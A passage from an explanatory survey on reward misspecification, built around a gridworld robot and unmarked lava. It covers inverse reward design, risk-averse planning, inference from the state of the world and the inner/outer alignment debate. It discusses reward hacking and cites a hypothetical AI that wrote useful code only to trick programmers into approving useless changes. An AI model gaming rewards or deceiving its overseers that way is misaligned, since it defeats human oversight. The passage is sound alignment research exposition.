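A robot that maximises the average score still drives through the lava, because that route averages 6 and the alternative averages 2. When scores are weighted sums, a route's average score over many sets of weights equals its score under the average weights, so a planner that uses averages ignores how far the weights spread. The average lava weight here is zero, the same as the weight Alice wrote. Hadfield-Menell said in the interview that planning on the average would not differ much from following the proxy literally. He added that, as far as the robot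 can tell, the strange red ground might be a magic carpet that carries it to the gold.

The result depends on the prior. If lava can be harmless or harmful but never good, with weights of 0 and −10 equally likely, the short route averages 1 and the detour still scores 2. The robot therefore takes the detour without any special caution. In this grid, a planner that maximises average reward crosses the lava whenever the average lava weight is above −4. If 0 and −10 are the only possible weights, it crosses when the probability of −10 is below 40%. A small chance of disaster can also be enough to make the robot take the detour. For example, a 99% chance of 0 and a 1% chance of −1,000 give an average of −10.

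Uncertainty alone therefore does not protect the robot. The inference stops it from trusting Alice's number, so its decision depends on the prior and on its attitude to risk.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues change the attitude to risk. In *risk-averse planning*, the robot looks for a plan that does acceptably under the bad hypotheses, even if another plan is better on average. Their version draws a sample of weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and chooses the route whose lowest score across the sample is highest:

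best route = argmax over ξ of [ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ) ].

In the grid, this compares −4 with 2 and selects the detour. It works only if some outcome has the same score under all the hypotheses, as the detour does here.

On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell defended risk aversion as a substitute for a better prior. His team had used a bell-shaped prior out of what he called laziness. Because some failures are catastrophic, a more realistic prior would put extra probability on extremely bad outcomes. The host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that adding probability equally to both extremes would not help, since the good outcomes would cancel the bad ones. Hadfield-Menell agreed that the prior would have to be lopsided. Risk aversion has a similar effect without requiring anyone to specify the prior's shape.

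### Taking the worst case cell by cell

A second version of the planner finds the worst case separately at each step:

best route = argmax over ξ of [ Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(sₜ) ],

where sₜ is the state at step t. With one unfamiliar terrain on the map, the two versions agree. With two, they can differ. Suppose the short route crosses a lava cell and an ice cell, and the robot has two hypotheses: either lava is worth −10 and ice +10, or the reverse. Over the whole route the two weights cancel under both hypotheses, so the worst case is 6 and the robot goes ahead. Taken cell by cell, the worst case is −10 for the lava and −10 for the ice, which brings the route to −14 and sends the robot around. The second version is more cautious because it combines bad news from hypotheses that cannot both be true.

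In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the cell-by-cell version substantially more robust. They suspect that sampling is the reason. If a route crosses two unfamiliar terrains, the whole-route version needs a single sampled hypothesis that is bad for both, while the cell-by-cell version can take the bad value for each terrain from a different sample. For example, if each terrain independently has a weight of +10, 0 or −10 with equal probability and the robot draws ten samples, the whole-route version has about a 31% chance of having no sample with −10 for both terrains. The cell-by-cell version has about a 3% chance of having no sample with −10 for at least one of them.

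Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, used the cell-by-cell minimum and also tried a softer rule, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from each state's average reward. In the grid with three equally likely weights, the variance at the lava cell is about 67. Under the softer rule, the agent takes the detour if the multiplier is above 0.06 and drives through the lava if it is below. Somebody has to choose the multiplier without help from Alice's reward function.

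Some follow-up work went back to planning with an average reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets a designer write a separate proxy reward for each of several training environments, combines the proxies into one posterior, and plans with the average of that posterior. This gives the robot more evidence about every terrain that appears in at least one environment. If lava appears in none of them, its weight affects none of the likelihoods, so the plan depends on the average lava weight in the prior.

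### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in *Lavaland*, a gridworld with four terrains, which are target, dirt, grass and lava. Apart from the targets, the training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The map generator makes neighbouring cells more likely to match, so the terrain comes in patches. The four test conditions differ in what the robot can perceive.

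| Condition | What the reward depends on | What happens at a lava cell |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | One indicator for each of the four terrains | The lava indicator switches on for the first time |
| Reward hacking | Three terrain indicators from each of two sensors | One sensor registers grass and the other registers the target |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers for each cell | The numbers follow an unfamiliar pattern |
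| Classifier features | A classifier's choice of dirt, grass or target, based on 50 numbers | The classifier has to choose one of the three |

The side-effects condition is the simplest form of Alice's problem. The robot has a lava feature, which is always zero in training, so the derivation above applies directly.

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score from a reward function in a way that defeats its purpose. In the reward-hacking condition, the two sensors always agree during training, so a reward based on either one explains the designer's choice equally well. At a lava cell, one sensor detects the target and the other detects grass. If the target has a weight of +1 and grass −0.2, for instance, one hypothesis values the cell at +1 and the other at −0.2. A robot that plans for the worst case uses −0.2, so it heads for a real target, which both sensors recognise. The robot cannot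 tell from the training reward how to divide the weight between the sensors, even though no feature was missing from that reward.

Both of these conditions supply convenient indicators, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede is unrealistic. In the other two, the terrain is *latent*: the robot cannot observe it directly. Each terrain produces 50 numbers drawn from its own bell-shaped distribution. For the raw-observations condition, the experimenters used 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target cells to fit a linear formula that predicts the intended rewards from the 50 numbers. The examples included no lava, but the formula still produces some arbitrary value for a lava cell.

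The method can work here without a lava feature. The reason is easiest to see if every cell shows exactly the average numbers for its terrain. The feature totals of any training route are then a mixture of three lists of numbers, one each for dirt, grass and target. Training can therefore fix at most three combinations of the 50 weights, which leaves at least 47 free. Unless the list for lava is a mixture of the other three, changing the free combinations can raise or lower the value of lava without changing the score of any training route. Rewards that implicitly penalise lava are therefore as good an explanation of the proxy as the reward the designer wrote, and worst-case planning takes them into account.

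For each condition, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a robot that follows the proxy literally with robots that use inverse reward design and worst-case planning, using both approximations of the normalising constant. They measured the fraction of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell and reported the results in bar charts without printed values. With terrain indicators, the robots that used inverse reward design reliably avoided lava and were less attracted to the cells that fooled one of the sensors. The pattern was essentially the same with raw observations, although the vertical axis for those conditions runs to 0.8, compared with 0.4 for the conditions with indicators.

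Classifier features were much harder for every method. The literal robot did worse because the classifier labels each cell separately and so has a good chance of mistaking at least one lava cell for the target. Inverse reward design did worse because the behaviour it learns from was planned using the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the 50 numbers. The inference has to find linear weights that reproduce that behaviour and estimate their uncertainty. Finding the weights is considerably easier when the proxy is already linear in the raw numbers.

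It is hard to judge from these results how useful the method is, because the outcome measure leaves out the length of the routes and whether the robot reached the target. A robot that never left its starting cell would have a perfect record of avoiding lava, so the measure cannot show how much caution interfered with the task. The reward designer was also simulated. One reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted a realistic task with a reward written by a person, and another asked what the chart's error bars denoted, which the published text does not explain. The experiments support the claim that the inference and the planner work together as intended in a small world, but they are weak evidence about anything larger. Krakovna doubted that an agent in a complex environment would easily notice which of its sensors had stopped agreeing.

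The difficulty in the latent conditions remains. According to *GIFT* (2026), a reward learned from demonstrations can match a person's preferences throughout training and still respond unpredictably to states with elements absent from training. In its example, a robot watches people keep a coffee cup away from a laptop and learns to avoid laptops, when it should have learned to keep liquids away from things that water can damage.

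### What the method takes for granted

The robot can only be uncertain among the rewards it considers possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use linear rewards and warn that the method is unlikely to perform well unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. They mention a robot that perceives terrain only as a colour, in amounts of red, green and blue. If lava's colour lies exactly halfway between those of dirt and the target, any linear reward that gives dirt 0.1 and the target 1 must give lava 0.55. Every candidate reward that fits the familiar terrains therefore gives lava the same fairly good value, and the worst case is also 0.55. The robot would be confident in this wrong value, and making it more cautious would not help, because it is cautious only where the candidate rewards differ.

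The model of the designer is also simple, treating errors as random slips that become rarer as β rises, whereas real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly. For example, lava might weaken the robot's wheels, with the damage taking a month to appear. If Ben watches the robot cross safely and writes a zero for lava, the formula cuts the probability of a −10 penalty to 0.1%, just as it would if he had considered lava and did not mind it. Combining several environments could make this worse. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* assumes that the designer's proxies are independent once the true reward is given, so a mistake that Ben repeats on five maps would count as five separate pieces of evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned to study systematic errors and to run experiments with human designers.

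Inverse reward design also needs a planner. The robot solves planning problems while inferring the posterior over rewards, then uses that posterior to plan again in deployment. "Inverse Reward Design" describes the planning during inference as a bottleneck. A learner that acts from a fixed policy does not use the posterior when it reaches lava. To benefit, it would have to train again with the uncertain reward on maps that contain the unfamiliar terrain, or at least something similar.

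Even when all the assumptions hold, inverse reward design can show that a preference is unknown, but not what it is. Mindermann and colleagues give the example of an assistant that buys plane tickets. Alice wants cheap flights, but would pay $5 extra to avoid a stopover and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. She first penalises only the price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, and it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, so she stops there. The assistant had not picked an overnight flight, so she never noticed that she had forgotten to penalise them, and later it buys one. Inverse reward design would correctly treat her preference about overnight flights as unknown. Mindermann and colleagues note that even a human would struggle to guess it from her dislike of stopovers, and they suggest asking her. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) likewise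 decides what to ask people based on which features the teaching left unsettled.

Lava differs from overnight flights in that hardly anyone would need to ask Alice whether she wants her robot to drive into it. People know the answer from experience that has nothing to do with her reward function, and in inverse reward design such knowledge can enter only through the prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the prior to whoever builds the robot. A reviewer who asked what to do about the prior conceded that there would be no universal answer.

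## The view that other evidence can fill in what the reward leaves out

Some researchers think an agent could use the same kind of background evidence that lets people avoid lava without having to ask. It might learn something from the missing penalty itself, the rules of the community it works in, the state people keep their surroundings in, or how people behave near danger.

### What people learn from an omission

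In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversations are usually cooperative. Listeners expect a speaker to give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires. When a speaker obviously gives too little, listeners look for an explanation in which the speaker is still trying to cooperate. Grice called the unstated conclusion they reach a *conversational implicature*.

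*Logic and Conversation* gives the example of a teacher writing a reference for a pupil who has applied for a job in philosophy. The teacher praises the pupil's English and regular attendance and writes nothing else. The teacher knows the pupil's work, so ignorance can't explain the omission, and someone who didn't want to help would not have written at all. The reader concludes that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy. In another example, someone planning a trip asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France." This answer is too vague to be useful, but here the natural explanation is that the speaker doesn't know the town.

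Grice thought the same expectations apply to practical help. If he needs four screws while mending a car, he expects his helper to hand him four, rather than two or six. A reward function could count as a contribution to a joint task in this sense, but Alice's missing lava penalty is not an implicature, because she doesn't know that she has left anything out. The teacher, by contrast, knows that the letter leaves out philosophy and expects the reader to notice.

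She could prevent the misunderstanding with a note saying that she had considered only grass and dirt. Speakers add such qualifications too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, telling a driver who is low on fuel that there is a station around the corner implies that it is open, unless the speaker adds "but I don't know whether it is open". The encyclopedia also reports the criticism that Grice's maxims are too loosely worked out to explain many implicatures, which is a problem for anyone who wants to program a robot to infer them.

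Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, use Bayes' rule to formalise part of this idea. In their comparison with a railway timetable, a passenger can conclude that a train doesn't stop at Oxford if Oxford isn't listed, because timetables list every stop. An omission is weaker evidence when the source is less likely to be complete.

They tested this on 95 Cardiff University students, who rated from 0 to 100 whether a university should accept a fictional applicant, James, to study mathematics. Some then read a reference that said only that James was punctual and tried to look smart. When the reference came from his maths teacher, their ratings fell. When it came from a tutor who met James once a term, the ratings did not reliably change. The difference between these two groups was modest, and reached significance only on a one-tailed test. Another group read a reference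 in which the teacher first praised James's mathematical ability, and the remark about punctuality then raised their ratings. The students' judgements therefore depended on what the writer could be expected to know and had already said.

### When a missing penalty is informative

The same reasoning applies to a missing penalty. As an illustration, suppose that a designer considers a given hazard with probability q, always penalises it if she considers it and it is dangerous, and never penalises anything safe. Let p be the probability that the feature is dangerous before the robot sees the reward function. A dangerous feature goes unpenalised with probability 1 − q, and a safe one always does. By Bayes' rule,

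P(dangerous | no penalty) = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

| Chance that the designer considered the hazard, q | Chance of danger, starting from 50% | Chance of danger, starting from 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 91% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 50% |

The literal view and inverse reward design both follow from the same formula, but they differ over whether Alice had lava in mind. Someone who treats her zero as indifference assumes that q is close to 1. Inverse reward design leaves her lava weight at its prior, which is what the formula gives when q is 0.

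Her test maps are not the only evidence about that. Suppose her function penalised deep water, cliffs and broken glass, although none of these appeared on her maps. She would evidently have thought beyond the maps, so the absence of a lava penalty would be more informative. A function that covered only grass and dirt would suggest a much lower q.

In the small grid, a robot that maximises its average score crosses the lava once it thinks there is less than a 40% chance that lava's weight is −10 rather than 0. If it starts at 50%, its estimate falls below 40% when q exceeds one third, so a robot that slightly overestimates how thorough its designer was can drive into the lava.

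In this model, an omission can lower the probability the robot assigns to danger or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it. Alice's zero therefore cannot supply the missing penalty, however the robot interprets it. The robot can learn that lava is bad only from other evidence.

### The unwritten terms of a contract

Employers face a version of Alice's problem whenever they hire someone. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. Economists call a contract *complete* if it specifies what the worker will receive for every action in every circumstance. Such a contract would align the worker with the employer perfectly, but people can rarely write one. They fail to foresee some circumstances, decide that others are not worth the cost of drafting terms for, and cannot describe or verify others well enough for a court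 to enforce the terms. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think most of these reasons also apply to rewards, and conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Yet people sign incomplete contracts all the time, and the results are usually tolerable.

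To explain why, they return to the box-moving robot and the vase. Suppose an employer hires a person to do the robot's job and pays her for each box she carries across the room. The contract does not mention vases, and there are none in the room when she starts. If one later appears in her path, she walks around it. She knows that if she broke it, her employer might charge her for the damage or fire her, others might hear about it, and she would feel ashamed. In legal terms, her contract contains an *implied term* against breaking the vase. Courts and social norms supply such terms, and both sides can roughly predict them. Implied terms also protect the worker, who does not have to finish the job if her employer locks her out.

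Giving the robot a rule against breaking things would not be enough. The boxes might contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to those same patients, who believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. Because norms vary so much with context, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing them all into a machine is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They argue that a robot must be able to predict whether the surrounding community would judge an action wrongful, and that its reward must fall when it predicts that they would. Fines and lost friendships are hard to apply to a machine, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see a penalty for predicted disapproval as a natural counterpart to guilt.

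This would work well for lava. Almost any community would condemn someone who drove an employer's robot into it, so a robot that could predict that condemnation would have the penalty its reward left out. However, the proposal is a conjecture about what any robust solution will need, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield did not build such a system. Language models now learn a great deal about norms from text, but that does not guarantee they will act on them.

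Contract theory also covers cases in which the robot can estimate the missing penalty only roughly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on jobs that are only partly measurable. Paying teachers by test scores can lead them to neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. The designer of a self-driving car might similarly weaken the reward for speed so that a less reliable reward for considerate driving has more effect. If Alice lowered the penalty per step in the grid from 1 to 0.25, the robot would go around the lava whenever the lava penalty was above 1, instead of above 4. With no lava penalty, it would still take the short route.

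### An intact vase as evidence

People's past actions shape the physical state of the places they live in, as well as their norms. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that Alice sends across a room to a purple door. A vase stands in the way, and she forgets to mention it. But she has been walking around this room for some time, and the vase is intact. If she did not care about it, she would probably have knocked it over by now.

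An intact vase can be strong evidence that Alice cares about it. Suppose she would have a 50% chance of breaking it on each trip across the room if she did not care about it, and would never break it if she did. If she did not care, the vase would survive five trips with probability 1/32. If the two possibilities were equally likely at the start, finding the vase intact after five trips would reduce the probability that she does not care from 50% to about 3%. If the vase stood in a corner where she never walked, it would survive in both cases and the probability would stay at 50%.

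Shah and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called *Reward Learning by Simulating the Past*. The robot sees only the state s₀ where it starts work, and assumes that Alice had been acting for T steps before that. Her reward is a weighted sum with unknown weights θ, and the robot models her choices much as maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning does. The probability that she takes action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q(s, a; θ)), where Q(s, a; θ) measures how much reward she can expect after taking that action.

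Since the robot did not see what she did, it adds up the probabilities of every history that could have led to the present state:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ), over all histories that end in s₀.

The probability of a history is the probability of its first state, multiplied at each step by the probability of Alice's action and the probability that the action had the result it did. The robot then searches for the weights that best explain s₀:

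1. It starts with trial weights and works out how Alice would have acted if they were right.
2. It finds the histories that end in s₀ and gives each one a share according to its probability under those weights.
3. It changes the weights in the direction that makes these histories more probable, taking their shares into account.
4. It repeats this until the weights settle, with a prior that discourages extreme values.

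Finally, the robot adds the reward it has inferred to the one that Alice specified:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λθ_spec.

The number λ sets how much weight Alice's instructions get relative to the inferred preferences. The two often conflict, because the inferred reward tends to be higher when the robot leaves things as they are, while Alice presumably switched it on to change something.

### Tests in small rooms

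Shah and colleagues compared their algorithm with three others on small gridworlds. One followed the specified reward literally. Another also penalised any change to the features of the starting state. The last, *relative reachability*, penalised actions that put states out of reach compared with doing nothing.

| Environment | Literal reward | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Simulating the past |
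|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to the door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, with a specified reward of zero | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, and the reward mentions the train | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
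| Train needs a battery, and the reward omits the train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's usual path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The train example shows why a general dislike of change is a poor substitute for knowing what people want. The robot that penalised any change immediately broke the train to stop it from moving. In the battery environments, both kinds of penalty counted using up a battery as damage. The robot that simulated the past saw that one battery was gone and the train was still running, and concluded that Alice wanted the train to run. It also concluded that she disliked batteries, because a wish to get rid of them would explain the missing one almost as well.

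In the apple example, the robot saw two apples in a basket and began to pick more, although nobody had asked it to. Shah and colleagues doubt that this is always desirable, because a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice set.

They built these environments to display the algorithm's properties, so the number of successes does not indicate how often it would work elsewhere. The algorithm also relies on strong assumptions. The robot must know exactly how the world responds to actions, or it could not tell whether the vase survived because Alice avoided it or because vases never break. The researchers chose the features by hand, including one for broken vases. The robot also needs a reasonable value for T. If T is too small, the robot learns little, because a few steps could have served many purposes. If T is too large, the robot still tends to learn what to avoid,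 but it underestimates Alice's interest in apples, because she would have had time to pick far more than two.

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed some of these restrictions. Its algorithm learns its own features and does not list every possible history. It learns to simulate backwards from the observed state to guess what the person did, then simulates forwards to see what someone with the currently estimated reward would do. If the current estimate is that Alice wants the vase broken, the forward simulations break it and the backward ones do not, so the algorithm shifts the reward towards intact vases. In a physics simulator, the method could reproduce some skills from a single snapshot, such as a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg. It still needs a simulator of the environment, and copying a skill is different from avoiding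 a hazard that the reward omits.

Both versions assume that the state of the world results from people acting on their preferences, which it often doesn't. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot could not easily tell from the mess how clean he wants the room to be.

### Hazards that nobody has had to avoid

The failure with the distant vase matters most for lava. In that room, the vase was far from Alice's shortest route but directly on the robot's. Alice would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the algorithm gave broken vases a weight close to zero. The robot then walked over the vase.

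The result changed when Shah and colleagues no longer gave the robot Alice's starting position. The robot then considered the possibility that she had come from the purple door, from which the shortest route went through the vase. Since the vase was intact, the robot inferred that she had probably avoided it, and it avoided the vase too. This was the right behaviour, but the inference relied partly on a detour that Alice might not have made. She might never have been near the vase, in which case the robot would have reached the same conclusion even if she had been indifferent to it.

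The robot can't get lucky in this way if no plausible history includes the hazard. Suppose that Alice has spent her life hundreds of miles from the nearest lava. Every history the robot can reconstruct then contains zero lava cells, so the histories provide no evidence about the lava weight, as in inverse reward design, and a weight that starts near zero stays there. The algorithm of Shah and colleagues then protects the robot less than inverse reward design with worst-case planning does, because it produces a single best estimate of the weights and doesn't track how uncertain each one is.

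Shah and colleagues point out a related gap. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but they did not put it there, and it stays breathable in spite of what they do. A robot that looks for signs of human effort would find none here, so it would not learn that people need oxygen. They consider this a minor problem for household robots but a potentially important one for more capable systems.

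The method could help if people had lived near the lava. For example, a footpath that bends around a lava pool is evidence that people were willing to walk farther to avoid the lava.

### Mistakes about what people could have chosen

A bend in a path is evidence that walkers were avoiding lava only if they could have gone straight. If a wall once blocked the direct route, they would have had to go around it whether or not there was lava. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about the options a person had. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she did not notice a cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

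They call the set of options a person chooses from the *choice set*. If C is the choice set and r(c; θ) is the reward of option c, the robot uses a likelihood of the same form as in inverse reward design:

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β r(c; θ)) / Σ exp(β r(c′; θ)), summing over every option c′ in C.

If the robot includes options in C that she never considered, it will treat them as options that she rejected.

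The error can reverse the robot's conclusion about lava. Suppose that Alice knows of two equally long routes, one with two lava cells and the other with three, and demonstrates the one with two. The robot thinks that her alternative was an equally long route with no lava. With β at 1 and three equally likely lava weights, her choice is evidence that she wants to avoid lava, but the robot treats it as evidence that she favours lava.

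| True lava weight | Probability if the alternative had three lava cells | Probability if the alternative had none |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | under 0.1% | 67% |
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| −10 | 67% | under 0.1% |

Alice chose the route with less lava, and the robot concludes that she probably likes lava.

Freedman and colleagues measured such effects in four 20-by-20 gridworlds containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in her choice set, and the robot inferred the reward assuming she had a different one. The robot's *regret* is how much lower it scored than a robot that knew the right set, so a negative value means that the mistake happened to help.

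| How the robot's choice set differs from the person's | Could the person choose the best option in either set? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks some of her options | Yes | 0.04 |
| It has all of her options and some extra | Yes | −0.04 |
| It lacks some of her options and has some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| It has all of her options and some extra | No | 0.228 |
| It lacks some of her options and has some extra | No | 2.059 |

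The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes did not change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The last row had a high average regret because of a few very bad cases, with a maximum of about 24.7. It was the only row where the person could choose the worst option in the robot's set, which leads the robot to infer the opposite of what she wants.

Those sets came from random draws, which Freedman and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. In another experiment, they gave the simulated person a more natural bias by having her consider only routes that ended at the goal. The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The person demonstrated a long route with some lava because none of the routes she considered was better, and the robot inferred the wrong reward, with a regret of 0.666.

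Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards giving the robot a large choice set, because this makes the disastrous last row less likely. This advice needs more care when a penalty is missing, because Alice was also choosing when she wrote her reward function, and she did not consider a function with a lava penalty. A robot that overestimated her choice set would assume that she had considered that function and rejected it, which is the same as overestimating q in the earlier calculation. The robot would do better to check its assumptions with her, as Freedman and colleagues also propose. If a person chooses something that the robot thought was impossible, the robot can detect its error and fall back on a safe policy, but it gets no such signal when a person omits a penalty.

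### What careful people reveal

Even a robot that knows a person's options may not learn how bad a hazard is. In the grid, anyone who puts the lava penalty above 4 will take the detour, so demonstrations look the same whether the penalty is 5 or 1,000. The difference matters when the robot later has to weigh a small risk of falling in against a long delay. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, propose using people's tendency to slow down and take more care near serious danger. They compare this to how young animals can learn to fear a predator from a parent's reaction without seeing an attack.

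The gridworld has a cliff along one edge, and moves sometimes go in a random direction. The demonstrator chooses a level of care, c, for each move. The move goes as intended with probability 1 − 2⁻ᶜ, and its cost rises in proportion to c. Each additional level of care halves the chance of a slip.

The level that a person chooses reveals how much she fears the fall. To simplify, suppose that every slip sends her over the edge, that the fall costs L, and that each level of care costs 1. She chooses c to minimise

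c + L × 2⁻ᶜ.

Raising her care from level c to c + 1 saves her L × 2⁻⁽ᶜ⁺¹⁾, so she keeps adding care until the next level would save less than 1. If L is 10 she stops at level 3, and if L is 1,000 she stops at level 9. An observer who sees her stop at level 3 can therefore infer that L is between 8 and 16, and one who sees her stop at level 9 can infer that it is between 512 and 1,024.

With 14 levels of care and 100 simulated demonstrations, Hanslope and Aitchison's method recovered the severity of the fall. A standard method that did not account for care identified the cliff but greatly underestimated the penalty, even with 10,000 demonstrations. The two methods also used different models of movement and behaviour, so the difference in results may not be due to care alone. Hanslope and Aitchison then tried a version of their method on ten games played by one of the researchers. The inferred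 rewards varied considerably but still captured the severity of the fall.

The player set the level of care by holding down a key, and a bar on the screen showed it. A robot watching people at work would have to estimate their care from something like their speed, and people slow down for many reasons besides danger. The demonstrators also knew about the cliff. Alice could teach her robot a great deal by slowing down near lava, but she would have to take it somewhere with lava and recognise the danger.

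## The view that the failure lies in what the policy learned

Inverse reward design and the methods that learn from intact vases both try to improve the reward function. But a robot that follows a fixed policy does not use that function when it encounters lava, so researchers who study trained policies ask what training taught the robot to do.

### Training uses only the rewards an agent receives

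Two copies of the robot, one with a lava weight of 0 and the other with a lava weight of −10, learn the same policy if they train on the same lava-free maps with the same random choices. At each step, both copies reach the same cell and receive the same reward, so the learning rule changes their policies in the same way and they choose the same next action.

This holds for any two reward functions that agree on every step the agent takes in training, however much they disagree elsewhere. *Pop quiz*, a post about how researchers classify alignment failures, concludes that if feedback is wrong only on inputs that training never included, correcting it does not change the resulting system. *Outer vs inner misalignment* similarly argues that, since no further training happens in deployment, the policy's behaviour there depends on the rewards it received earlier and on how it generalises from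 them, whatever reward the function would assign in the new situation.

However, exploratory moves count as steps, so one accidental visit to lava during training would make the two copies diverge. Leike and colleagues also suggest asking for feedback on hypothetical situations produced by a generative model. An imagined lava cell could then bring the penalty into training without any real lava.

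Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test of when this kind of ambiguity matters. They study how to infer a reward function from data, but the test carries over. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R produces, and let g(R) be whatever someone wants to get from it. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of reward functions,

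f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

For Alice's robot, f(R) is the training record on lava-free maps and g(R) is the best route in deployment. The weights 0 and −10 give the same f. If deployment has no lava either, they also give the same g, and nobody needs to know which weight is right. On the small grid, g is the short route for weight 0 and the detour for weight −10, so the test fails, however many lava-free trips are added to the training record.

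The same equivalence makes it hard to say where the fault lies. Many researchers call a wrong objective an *outer* alignment failure and bad generalisation from a correct one an *inner* failure. *Pop quiz* describes an informal survey of more than ten alignment researchers. They considered an AI that was rewarded in training for code changes that programmers found useful. It later forced people to spend all day approving useless changes. A majority called this an outer failure. Almost all of them called it an inner failure in a version where the AI had written useful code only to trick the programmers, although this was the same story with more detail.

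One problem is that the labels can depend on what reward people would have given in situations that never arose. If we compare Alice's written function with her true preferences, the robot with a lava weight of 0 has an outer failure and the robot with −10 has an inner one, even though they have the same policy. If we look only at the rewards the robots received, which were all correct, both failures are inner. The second classification is more useful to someone fixing a learner, because it directs attention to the training maps.

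### Whether a trained agent aims at reward

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that people often misunderstand what reward does in *policy gradient* methods, which adjust a policy directly towards actions that led to high reward. Reward in these methods makes certain actions more likely in certain kinds of situation, and Turner thinks it is usually a mistake to treat it as a measure of how good each outcome is.

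Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. At those moments the robot's network is processing trash and cans, so training strengthens its tendency to recognise trash, grab it and put it away. Turner sees no reason for the robot to start wanting the button pressed. The button presses may have caused every change in its policy without the robot ever considering them when deciding what to do.

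Some theorems guarantee that a learner will eventually find the best policy for its reward function, but only if it explores very thoroughly. Lecture slides from MIT give the conditions for *Q-learning*, a method that estimates the future reward from each action in each state. The agent must visit every state and try every action infinitely often, and the size of its updates must shrink at a suitable rate. Turner replies that a real agent that tried every action even once would quickly kill itself. Alice's robot never visits lava in training, so the theorem doesn't guarantee what it will do there.

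Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, objected in a comment on Turner's essay. He argued that an agent that understands the world well will tend to score better by choosing the actions it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task. *Gradient descent*, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters in small steps, should therefore favour reward-seeking over time. He added that incomplete exploration would prevent this only if reward matched task completion perfectly, which is an extremely strong condition.

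Turner answers that selecting for something does not always produce agents that aim at it. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people care more about food, friends and their own children than about how widely their genes spread. An agent might also avoid experiences that would change what it cares about, and training cannot update it on experiences it never has.

This dispute matters for the lava example because a reward-seeking robot could respond to a penalty it had never received. Suppose lava-free training produced a robot that reads its reward function and acts accordingly. It would take the detour if the function gave −10 for lava and drive through the lava if it gave 0. The two copies would still have the same policy, but they would read different numbers in deployment. If Turner is right that such robots are unlikely, Alice's number has no influence on where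 the robot drives.

Christiano's argument is strongest for agents that can model how people score them. A robot that learned to cross lawns by trial and error has no such model, so Turner's account fits it better. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner (2025) concedes that more capable systems such as language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen their existing reasoning about reward. Turner has come to consider direct reward-seeking more likely since 2022, but still expects that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

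### What happens to the lava weight

A simple learner shows what training does to an input that is never active. Suppose the robot predicts the score of a route ξ with a weighted sum,

V(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + w₃φ₃(ξ),

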